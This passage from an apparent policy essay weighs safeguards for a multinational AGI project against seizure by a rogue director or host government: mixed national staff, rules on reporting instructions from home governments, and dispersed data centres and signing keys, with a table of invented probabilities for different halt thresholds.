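Mixed teams make it harder for one country's staff to leave with a working part of the project. But if a country recalls its staff, it leaves gaps in nearly every team, so the project would need to train backups from other countries. Mixing teams also lets more countries see the most sensitive work. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) regards the difficulty of preventing espionage with staff from all over the world as a serious weakness of any "CERN for AGI". Vetting would help, but strict vetting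 by the host could leave the project with staff mostly from the host country.

A multinational team also offers little protection if the host government sends in the police. It helps against people inside the project who need one another's cooperation, and that is more true of a rogue director's helpers than of a host government.

### Rules about instructions from home

Governments could declare their conditions before joining, such as the military uses they would refuse to support and the test results that would justify a halt. The UN's Congo brigade shows that this can work, at least until the enemy changes. Declared conditions would help most in a quarrel between members, because some disputes would then be about what the conditions mean rather than whether a member is loyal.

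They also have drawbacks. Nine governments could spend a year negotiating the list while companies outside the project carried on. Nobody could foresee every case, and a government might treat anything missing from the list as something it had never agreed to. A would-be plotter could also learn from the list which governments were likely to stand aside. The list would do almost nothing to stop a host that had already decided to break the treaty.

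A project could also copy the UN's rule that troops must report instructions from their own governments, although contingents kept calling home. Staff may hold these conversations in secret if there is no penalty for breaking the rule, but a harsh penalty would make them afraid to speak to their own embassies.

In an AGI project, reports of instructions from national governments would normally go up the chain of command to the director. An engineer who suspected the director, and whose ministry had told her to stop cooperating, would then have to inform the person she was trying to stop. The reports should instead go to an inspector who answers to all the governments, and staff should be free to warn their own governments of a suspected seizure. A ministry could easily abuse that exception by describing ordinary interference as vigilance, but the risk seems worth accepting, because without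 the exception the rule would silence the people best placed to expose a director.

### Spreading out the machines and the keys

Moving machines and keys abroad is the main protection against a host government, because it reduces what that government would gain by seizing the rest. Bostrom argues that a government is less likely to attempt confiscation if it knows that important assets overseas would be out of its reach. As a last resort, partners could also seize whatever was on their own soil. Bostrom proposes a version of the coded permissions described earlier, in which data centres keep running only while enough countries send signed messages, but he leaves the required number open.

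That number sets the project's trade-off between the risk of a takeover and the risk of deadlock. The table compares three settings for nine founders, again with invented probabilities. In a takeover, each of the eight founders other than the host independently withholds its message with probability 0.6. In an ordinary dispute, each of the nine does so with probability 0.1.

| Messages needed to keep running | Founders who can force a halt | Chance of halting a host's takeover | Chance of a halt in an ordinary dispute |
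|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Any 1 | 0.999 | 0.61 |
| 6 | Any 4 | 0.83 | 0.008 |
| 4 | Any 6 | 0.32 | 0.00006 |

If any one founder can stop the machines, a takeover will almost certainly fail, but the work will also be interrupted in most weeks once members start to quarrel. If it takes six founders to stop them, the project will hardly ever stop by accident, but a host could expect a takeover to succeed about two times in three. The middle setting of four looks much the best on these figures. It looks less good if the partners act as a bloc, because then either all of them withhold their messages or none do, and requiring four has the same effect as requiring six.

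Dispersal has drawbacks that the table leaves out. More sites need more guards, and a host government could keep the sites on its territory after a quarrel, as China kept Nexperia's assembly plants. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticises the AI 2040 plan's idea of placing Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Friedman calls such machines economic hostages, and thinks their vulnerability could tempt a government to seize or sabotage them, or to destroy them in a false alarm. The objection is weaker among close allies, but allies would most need the machines abroad once they were no longer close.

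Outside competitors would also catch up during a halt, so the founders would be under growing pressure to end it on almost any terms. They could agree in advance that any halt expires after a month unless they vote to renew it. That would prevent a permanent deadlock, but a host government that had seized the buildings would only have to wait a month for the halt to expire.
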